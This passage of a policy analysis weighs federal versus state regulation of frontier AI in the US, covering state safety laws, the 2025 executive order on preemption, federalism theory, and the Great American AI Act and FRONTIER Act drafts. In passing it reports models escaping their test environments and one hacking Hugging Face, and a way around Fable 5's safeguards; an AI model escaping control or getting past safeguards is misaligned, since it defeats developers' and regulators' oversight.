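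The content of the new laws matters more than their number. The Massachusetts bill reproduces the California text, so it would mainly add another set of filings. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah would also require a published plan for protecting children, and Michigan's would require an outside auditor, as Illinois's law does.

Strict provisions often disappear before a bill becomes law. New York's legislators started with a requirement for third-party evaluation and later removed it. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but cut it from the final text. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Illinois kept its audit requirement, however, so an analyst should still include the strict provisions of pending bills in the forecast but give them less weight.

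That comparison runs only through June 2026. CSIS found that mandatory shutdown powers had lost support and that none of the newer bills contained them. But in November, the Governor of California's office proposed such a power, along with baseline standards that could apply to many more companies than the few SB 53 covers.

Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on these proposals (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills pass. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to enact similar measures. California therefore seems likely to tighten its law somewhat in 2027, so the first baseline, in which nothing changes, is more useful as a reference point than as a prediction.

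In Utah, however, White House pressure delayed a frontier AI bill but may not have stopped it. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew the bill this year after the White House called it unfixable. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring it back next session.

**State laws fall or weaken.** A court might strike down a law, a state might agree not to enforce it, or a legislature might replace it with something milder. Since December 2025 the White House has been trying to bring about all three.

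### The executive campaign against state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes the claim that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump instead gave federal agencies a series of tasks:

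- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, including any that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce was also to make states with listed laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
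- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

The FCC's task is the closest match to the frontier laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties, but it has been among the slowest to start. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said the day after the signing that the commission would open a proceeding. But the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its list, and by late April that list was more than a month overdue, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). In a late-November review of the year, Broadband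 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main attempts to override state AI laws as the order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement, and did not include an FCC standard.

The FCC had separately raised preemption in an inquiry about building wired networks, asking about state laws that seek "to govern or limit uses of AI". Twenty-three attorneys general, including California's, replied that this reached far beyond the commission's authority. They argued that none of the state AI laws they described was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* (2025). If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard, it would face the same objection in court. An analyst can reasonably assign a low probability to FCC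 preemption over the next few years.

The broadband money could have a more immediate effect. The BEAD program pays for internet connections in places without good service, and the order targets its "non-deployment" funds, which is money for purposes other than building networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed money at about $20 billion in June. In September NTIA, the agency in charge, said some of the remaining $21 billion would go to unserved homes and businesses, and that further guidance on non-deployment funds was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

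An even split of the $21 billion among the program's 56 states and territories would give each $375 million. The actual amount at stake varies by state, but a legislature could easily decide that a frontier law with mostly national benefits is not worth losing even part of its share. The order also invites agencies to offer grants in return for a binding promise not to enforce a state law during the grant period. In a baseline, a law covered by such a promise would count as suspended, because it stays on the books but developers face little risk of a penalty for ignoring it.

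On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. In its announcement, the FTC said that AI companies may be deceiving customers if they distort a system's outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

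Little of the proposal applies to frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident does not make a model produce false answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In addition, a policy statement does not bind courts. The proposal therefore has little effect on the baseline, though it does suggest how the administration might argue against other laws.

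### How Colorado changed its law before a ruling

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier AI, but it is the clearest example of what federal pressure can do. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

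Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that when the FTC published its proposal seven weeks later, the law it singled out was already gone.

A lawsuit can weaken a state law without producing a judgment, so an analyst who counted only court defeats would underestimate how likely the third baseline is. But the lawsuits may have contributed little to the weakening of Colorado's act. Legislators there had already postponed it in 2025, and businesses and the governor had wanted changes from the start. The frontier laws have had more support from the industry they regulate, and political pressure in California is now towards stricter rules. Colorado shows that a state can weaken its law quickly, but it gives little basis for predicting that California, New York or Illinois will do so.

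### Whether courts would strike the laws down

One ground the order gives the task force for challenging state laws is that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long read this as a limit on what states may do even when Congress has not acted. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens.

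Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that such out-of-state effects make a state law almost automatically invalid. The Court held that the Constitution mainly forbids discrimination against out-of-state businesses.

The producers also argued that the law failed the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a state law, even an evenhanded one, if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument by five votes to four, but no single explanation won a majority. Some justices thought judges had no way to weigh money against moral concern for animals. Others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. A majority of the Court left the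 balancing test in place.

The three frontier laws treat developers from every state alike, so a discrimination claim would be weak. After *Ross*, the laws' effects in other states would not be enough to strike them down. Under the balancing test, a challenger would have to show that the burden of complying clearly exceeds the value of reducing the chance of mass deaths. That would be difficult while the three laws share most of their wording. It would become easier if states imposed conflicting duties, such as incompatible requirements for the same safety test. The risk of a court defeat is therefore higher in the baseline where more states legislate, so the second and third forecasts are not independent.

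The First Amendment may be the more serious threat, because the frontier laws require companies to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court covering California blocked part of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A safety framework is less politically charged than a hate speech policy, and courts generally allow states to require plain factual disclosures. But a company could argue that a published judgment about catastrophic risk is an opinion.

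If the challenge succeeded, a court might strike down the publication duties but leave the rules on confidential incident reports and whistleblowers in place. An analyst should therefore model each provision separately in the third baseline. In the earlier example, losing half the state protection would leave $30 million a year in benefits, so the federal rule would add $50 million a year rather than $20 million.

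### What developers would do anyway

Some of the work that state laws require would continue without them. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe. CSIS compared these two frameworks, six American state bills and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some form of publication. The EU regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

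A developer that has already written a risk assessment for European regulators can reuse much of it to comply with California or federal rules. The analyst should count only the remaining cost, such as rewriting the document in the required form or publishing parts that the company would otherwise keep private. The analyst should also not credit a federal rule with the benefits of a test that the EU already requires. These estimates have to be made separately for each company, because Meta, for example, declined in 2025 to sign the EU code of practice that spells out these duties.

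The baseline should also include the federal government's voluntary arrangements with AI companies, for as long as both sides are likely to continue them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. In June the White House added a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models.

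Developers can abandon promises more easily than legal duties, which is much of the reason for turning promises into law. Suppose a developer does testing that prevents $10 million a year in expected harm, and there is a one-in-five chance that it would stop if no law required it. A law that made the testing mandatory would have an expected benefit of $2 million a year. Counting the full $10 million would credit the law with testing the developer would probably do anyway, and counting nothing would assume that the developer would never stop. One-fifth of the testing costs should likewise be counted, while the cost of any paperwork that only the law requires counts in full.

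Voluntary practice may also depend on state law. Companies may publish safety frameworks partly because they expect legislators to require something stricter if they don't. If Congress displaced state law without replacing it, that pressure would ease, and the chance of a company cutting back might rise above one in five. An analysis that held voluntary practice fixed across every option would miss this effect.

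### Measuring from before or after a statute

If Congress settles preemption in a statute, the agency that writes the first rule under it should, as Clark advises, compare the rule's effects with conditions before the statute. It may add a comparison with conditions after the statute. The invented figures from earlier show how far apart the two results can be. Suppose the statute displaces the state laws, and the agency's rule then requires the $50 million of safety work that prevents $80 million in harm. Compared with conditions before the statute, the country gains $80 million in protection but loses the $60 million that the states were providing, a net gain of $20 million. Costs also rise by $20 million, so the statute and the rule together break even.

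If the agency sets its baseline after the statute takes effect, the state laws are already gone. The analysis then credits the rule with the full $80 million in benefits against $50 million in costs, for a net benefit of $30 million, the same result as the analysis that left out state laws. The agency's arithmetic would be correct, since the rule does add that much once the state laws are gone. But a member of Congress who used the figure to defend the statute would be counting $60 million of protection that people already had under the state laws.

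## Testing whether the problem needs federal rules

After setting a baseline, the analyst can ask whether frontier AI needs a federal rule. Under Circular A-4, that depends mainly on whether the harm crosses state lines.

### Where the harm would fall

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could strike any state. Someone in Texas could use a model trained in San Francisco to design a pathogen, and the first victims could be in Ohio.

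OMB's acid rain example is similar, but acid rain mostly falls downwind of the plants that cause it, and nobody can say in advance which states a dangerous model would harm. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, gives formulas that separate such cases. Let Qᵢ be environmental quality in state i, and eᵢ the pollution released there:

- **Local:** Qᵢ = g(eᵢ). Quality depends only on the state's own pollution. Drinking water comes close to this.
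- **Partial spillover:** Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ). Quality depends on how much each state pollutes and where it lies. Acid rain belongs here.
- **National:** Qᵢ = f(E), where E is the country's total pollution. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is released.

Catastrophic risk from frontier AI fits the national formula best if Q stands for safety and e for the risk that developers create. A poorly guarded model endangers Ohio equally whether its developer works in California or Texas. Oates concludes that the central government should set the standard for problems of this kind, because no state controls the risk its own residents face.

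The R Street Institute, a think tank, proposes a similar division on constitutional grounds, leaving local matters to the states and interstate commerce to the federal government. Neither argument covers every AI law. For example, if a city uses bad software to assign school places, most of the harm stays in that city.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

Oates set out the economics behind this test in 1972, in what he called the decentralisation theorem. The theorem assumes that central provision saves no money and that each place's choice affects only its own residents. Under those conditions, letting each place set its own standard leaves people at least as well off as one uniform national standard, and better off where needs differ. Any place could still choose the uniform standard, so a government that serves its residents would depart from it only to benefit them.

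Uniform federal rules can be costly. Oates describes a study by Dinan and colleagues of a federal limit on certain radioactive contaminants in drinking water. Treatment costs far more per household in small water systems. Households in the smallest systems lost an estimated $650 or more a year under the limit, and only the very largest systems gained.

Frontier AI doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the spillovers are large and regional preferences probably vary too little for local choice to offer much. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that state rules are better, but federal rules could still be worse, since a uniform national standard can also be badly set. Oates treats the choice between flawed local rules and flawed national ones as an empirical question.

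Larger spillovers can also weaken the case for federal rules. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that they can narrow the advantage of central control when local governments would spend more than the central one, because centralizing would then cut spending that benefits more people. This could well apply to frontier AI if California demands more safety work than Congress would.

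### How a single state can get it wrong

A state can regulate too little because most of the benefits go to people outside it, or too much because most of the costs fall on them. Simple algebra shows which error to expect.

Suppose a rule has national benefits B and national costs C, so it is worth having if B is greater than C. A state receives a share b of the benefits and bears a share c of the costs. Legislators who count only their own residents will pass the rule if bB is greater than cC, that is, if B/C is greater than c/b. If b and c are equal, these legislators will pass the rule only when it is worth having for the whole country.

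California has about 12% of the US population, so it might receive 12% of the benefits of preventing a catastrophe. Its share of the costs could be higher, because many developers' employees and owners live there. If that share were 36%, legislators who considered only their own state's interests would want $3 of national benefits for every $1 of national costs, and would reject many worthwhile rules. Illinois has about 4% of the population. If it bore 2% of the costs, legislators there who reasoned the same way would accept a rule that produced just over 50 cents of national benefits for every $1 of national costs.

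The cost shares are invented, but it is plausible that the developers' home state tends to regulate too little and other states too much. The history of outside audits partly fits this pattern, since Illinois kept its audit requirement and California did not. But New York, which has far fewer developers to protect, also dropped an audit requirement. Illinois also acted after Anthropic's Mythos model had made the danger easier to see, which may help explain its decision.

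State politicians also consider people outside their own states. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that when Newsom announced his November proposals, he said California was "showing the country what responsible leadership looks like". A governor who wants national credit has a reason to care about safety in other states.

Environmental research suggests that states do free-ride, but that the effect is sometimes modest. *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (2005) estimated that free-riding made water quality 4% worse downstream of states that had authority over water permits, at a cost of $17 million a year. Oates also cites evidence that states spend relatively little on endangered species that need large habitats or conflict with economic development.

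There is less support for a race to the bottom. Researchers found no general decline in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control after the Reagan administration handed more environmental work to the states. A study covering 1977 to 1994 found that stricter neighbors raised a state's spending, while laxer neighbors had no apparent effect. Yet in one survey, 88% of state environmental officials said that concern about industry moving away affected their state's decisions. So officials may worry about relocation without weakening their rules much.

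### Whether California fears losing its developers

California has a lot to lose. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2026), an industry association, counts 33 of the top 50 privately held AI companies there. It also reports that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $122 billion in AI funding in 2025, more than three-quarters of the US total.

Companies have used the risk of businesses and workers leaving the state in their lobbying. In an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, the tougher bill that Newsom later vetoed, OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's concern that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying weakened SB 53 too the following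 year. Up to that point, California looked like a host state that regulated too little.

Since then, some developers have asked for more regulation. OpenAI had opposed the original SB 53. It asked California to strengthen the law after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). Large developers may favor rules that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals, so their support doesn't prove that stricter rules are worth the cost. It does make a threat to leave over such rules less believable.

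### Evidence of firms moving or withholding models

A company could not avoid most of these duties by moving its headquarters. When OpenAI raised the possibility in 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, called it a "tired argument". He said the bill would cover any business serving Californians, wherever it was based (Fortune, 2024). New York's law works the same way.

In research that Oates reviews, new plants in polluting industries opened at a rate 26% to 45% higher in areas with lighter air quality rules. A factory can escape a local emissions limit by moving, but an AI developer would also have to give up its local customers. A developer with $500 million in annual American revenue, 12% of it from California, would lose $60 million a year by giving up its Californian customers. Publishing a safety framework and filing reports probably costs far less.

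The known threats and departures mostly concern other things:

- OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement on the restructuring that October.
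- Google's founders moved many of their personal companies to Nevada and Florida during the debate over a proposed wealth tax, according to heise online's *Missing Link*. These included companies that manage their yachts.
- Business and political leaders in Massachusetts saw the same tax as a chance to attract AI talent, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Boston Seizes on California Billionaire Tax to Lure AI Talent* (2026).

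California's technology sector has also lost jobs, including about 73,500 in 2025, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group dates the decline to mid-2022, more than three years before SB 53 took effect. No frontier developer appears to have moved away or withheld a model because of that law. But the evidence covers only eleven months of fairly light duties, so it is a weak guide to how companies would respond to California's newer proposals.

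Those proposals carry a greater risk of regulating too much. A duty to publish a document imposes few costs on customers in other states. But if California ordered an emergency shutdown and the developer could not confine it to the state, the whole country would lose the model. If that cost 100 million American users $1 a day each, a ten-day shutdown would cost $1 billion. About $880 million would fall on people outside California, who have no vote on the officials who gave the order. Such an order could still be right if the danger were large enough, but California would bear only a small part of the cost of a mistake.

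### Whether one state's law protects everyone

Supporters of state regulation can reply that a single large state is enough to protect everyone, because developers generally release one model nationally.

Self-driving cars offer a recent parallel. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo's driverless taxis off the state's freeways, and the company then pulled its cars from highways in all its markets (Lansing 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). A new California law on chatbots could also set a national standard, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini 2026).

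The reply holds for changes to the model itself, but not for everything in the law. Waymo's wider withdrawal was voluntary. A developer could block California customers by billing address if a rule became expensive enough. Incident reports go to California's officials, and other states have no automatic right to see them. Ohio would keep this protection only as long as California's legislature chose to provide it.

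The reply doesn't weaken the case for a federal role either. If one state's decision changes the product everywhere, any mistake in that decision also affects the product everywhere. OMB had this kind of spillover in mind.

### What states cannot easily do

Even a well-written state law would leave some testing undone. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details matter, and much of that knowledge is classified. OpenAI made this point in its 2024 letter and argued that federal defense, intelligence and technical agencies should handle such risks. It added that states would compete with those agencies for the same few experts. OpenAI was trying to defeat a bill at the time, but the shortage of experts is a fair concern.

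States also have limited legal reach. A foreign company with no office, employees or paying customers in Illinois can publish a model for anyone to download. The federal government cannot easily stop the downloads either, but it can use sanctions, trade controls and diplomacy.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, makes the fullest version of the federal capacity argument. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that serious national security risks from AI may arrive within ten years, and possibly within two. He thinks only the federal government has the resources and constitutional position to carry out the complex regulation needed to handle them. He argues that an agency cannot build the necessary expertise in days or months, so it should start before the emergency.

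His main example is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. It would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body. CAISI would write rules for outside auditors, license them and revoke the licenses of bad ones. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum standard for the safety frameworks that developers publish.

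Bullock contrasts this with the Illinois audit. The Illinois act requires audits to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing developers the least trouble. He therefore fears a race to the bottom among auditors rather than among states. If an agency could revoke auditors' licenses, lenient auditors would risk losing theirs.

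He sees a similar weakness in California's framework requirement and calls xAI's published framework brief and general. He grants that New York's regulator can write some rules, but doubts that a state financial services agency could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

The claim that no state can match federal expertise is stronger for Illinois than for California, which has a very large economy and much of the world's AI talent nearby. Since Bullock wrote, California has also passed its laws on independent assessors and auditors. Oates's more general reply, from environmental policy, is that a central agency can do the research and share it while states continue to write rules. For example, CAISI could test models for biological risk and give state regulators a summary they are cleared to see. States could then use federal expertise without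 a federal rule. Licensing one set of auditors for the whole country would be harder to arrange this way.

### The June order on Fable 5

Bullock's case for urgency rests partly on what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, days after the model's release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The company then needed a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

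Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because restricting use by nationality was too difficult (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). A rule aimed at some users therefore affected all of them.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws. It had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence. The company also said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

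Commerce probably relied on its power to tell companies privately that they need an export license for activities linked to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). It had often used this power for chip exports to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the Anthropic requirement as extending controls on technology transfers to the mere use of a model. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, ending an 18-day suspension, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

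Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise. He complains that officials seemed caught by surprise and improvised a licensing system from powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company. He concludes that Congress should create a proper system.

The episode supports him on the need for a statute, but it also shows that legal power does not ensure competence. The federal government could take a model away from every user within hours, yet it gave the public no reasons and reversed itself in less than three weeks. More staff and clearer procedures might prevent a repeat, but they would not guarantee better judgment.

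### Whether federal capacity would arrive

The capacity argument is a forecast, so a regulatory analysis should count the benefits of a future federal agency only to the extent that the agency is likely to exist, have enough staff and use its powers.

Political will is the largest uncertainty. The Commerce Department would run much of the system in the draft, and Bullock notes that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Lutnick also signed the Fable 5 letter, so the department may alternate between neglect and sudden intervention. Bullock argues that a statute would still be useful because a later or more worried administration could use its powers. That is reasonable, but the benefits would then come later and should be discounted.

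Congress may also be slow. In August, a commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that the fight over preemption could derail legislation that the country needs regardless. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes a gap between what lawmakers know and what good rules require as they consider a draft of nearly 270 pages. Once an act passes, the agency still has to hire people and write the rules.

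A break-even calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose state laws prevent $60 million in expected harm a year, and a federal system would take two years to start and then prevent $200 million a year if it worked. Over five years, ignoring discounting and compliance costs, a working federal system would prevent $600 million in harm. If Congress displaced the state laws immediately, the country would lose $300 million in protection, so the federal system would need at least a 50% chance of working to break even. If the state laws stayed in force until the federal rules began, the loss would be $180 million and the required chance would fall to 30%. If they stayed in force throughout, the federal system would have no lost protection to make up.

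The spillover test therefore supports some federal role in frontier AI, most clearly in classified testing, auditor licensing and dealing with foreign developers. Federal agencies could do all of this while state laws remain in force, so the test doesn't show that those laws should be displaced. Bullock would accept replacing the three frontier laws with equivalent federal duties. But he considers the draft harmful on balance as written, because for three years it would also displace many other state laws on AI development, including ones not yet written.

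## The options to compare, from no federal rule to displacing state law

A federal role in licensing auditors or testing models leaves open what should happen to state law. Congress has to decide which duties to place on frontier developers and, separately, whether states may keep their own laws and pass new ones. These decisions can combine in at least six ways.

| Option | What developers must do | What states may still do | Who enforces | Nearest real example |
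|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal rule | Follow each state's law | Keep and add laws | State attorneys general | The position today |
| Federal floor | Meet the federal minimum and any stricter state law | Keep and add stricter laws | Federal and state officials | SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 |
| Federal rule whose filings states accept | File once under the federal rule, then meet any state duties it doesn't cover | Decide which federal filings to accept; keep and add laws | Federal and state officials | Clauses in the three state laws |
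| Freeze on new state duties | Follow the federal rule and existing state laws | Enforce existing duties, add none | Federal and state officials | FRONTIER Act, on one reading |
| Federal ceiling on covered matters | Follow only the federal rule on those matters | Regulate everything else | Federal officials, and states if Congress lets them | FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors describe it |
| Moratorium with no federal duties | Follow general law only | Enforce general laws, such as those on fraud | Whoever enforces the general law | The 2025 moratorium |

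If Washington adopts no rule, nothing changes from the baseline, so that option has no costs or benefits of its own.

The other five differ most in how they treat a state that wants to do more. Suppose Ohio decides in 2028 to make developers report escaped models within 24 hours. It could do so under a floor, or under a federal rule whose filings states accept. A freeze would stop Ohio but let California keep enforcing its 15-day deadline. A ceiling on incident reporting would stop both states and set a federal deadline instead. A moratorium with no federal duties would leave developers with no deadline.

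### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. States could still have applied general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the ban would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". No state had a frontier law yet, so for catastrophic risk the ban would mainly have stopped states from enforcing SB 53 and its successors before 2035.

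Supporters argued that dozens of differing laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to give companies relief from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in a *New York Times* essay. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast, and wanted a federal transparency standard instead. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected that Congress was taking away protections without offering any of its own.

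Senate rules keep provisions with no real budget effect out of budget bills, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed on a five-year version. It exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn soon withdrew her support because she feared the condition would leave children and artists unprotected. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1.

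The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed. House Republican leaders revived the effort in November, trying to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December after members of both parties resisted. About a week later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he started the executive campaign against state laws and told his advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

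The White House published the result, a national legislative framework, on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called inherently interstate, and from penalising developers when other people use their models to commit crimes. States would keep their child protection laws, general consumer protection laws, zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House also advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

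For catastrophic risk, the March proposal comes close to a moratorium with no federal duties, except that it has no end date. It also shares the moratorium's main weakness under Circular A-4. Interstate effects are a good reason for a federal rule, but the White House used them to argue for removing state rules on development without replacing them with a federal rule on catastrophic risk.

### The Great American AI Act draft

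In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would place federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for preempting some state laws for three years. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes an almost all-encompassing bill that also covers cybersecurity and the workforce. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its requirements for frontier models cover transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification.

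The draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and spare laws on use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This distinction is hard to apply to the frontier laws. A developer's security for its unreleased models clearly concerns development, but the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so a state could argue that this requirement regulates deployment.

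Trahan's office tried to remove the doubt with an accompanying document that, Roll Call reported, described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The title of Section 121 uses the same word in the contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper was a little more cautious, concluding in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the language "could preempt" all three state laws.

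The same document named two California laws outside frontier safety. The draft would displace AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which covers watermarking AI content. Wherever the draft displaces a state duty without imposing a matching federal one, it works as a three-year moratorium. An analyst would therefore have to divide the draft by subject, treating it as a ceiling for catastrophic risk and as a moratorium for some other subjects.

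A three-year ban would also leave the state laws on the books, and states could enforce them again when it ended. A company deciding whether to dismantle its California compliance team would have to guess whether Congress would renew the ban, so some of the expected saving might never appear.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, advised Congress to pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

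### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier developers and adds duties as companies grow:

- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new model. It reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
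- A *large* developer also publishes a safety framework and follows it, hires an outside auditor every year, summarizes the risks of its internal use of models every three months and registers its owners each year. Over the previous 36 months it must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, also hires a licensed independent verification organisation. This body judges whether the company's precautions are adequate and reports at least every six months.

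A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run most of this. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to issue three sets of rules, covering minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing of verification organisations, and how big a change to a model or framework must be to trigger further duties. The US attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the reports and could sue for the same penalties, but their cases would pause if the federal government sued over the same violations.

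States would therefore keep an enforcement role even if they lost their own laws. Ohio's attorney general would gain powers that Ohio doesn't have now by opting in.

The bill is stricter about reporting incidents than the state laws are. Under those laws, a developer generally has to report a model's escape from its control only if the escape causes death or injury. The federal definition covers any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, so it would probably include the earlier example of an escaped model that copies customer records and injures nobody. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, pointed to a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment the same week and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER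 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Other parts of the bill are weaker. It penalises false statements only in transparency reports, ownership registrations and the reports that very large developers file after an assessment, while the states forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk more generally. The bill also drops the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the omission odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for any employee but does nothing to protect the jobs of those who use it.

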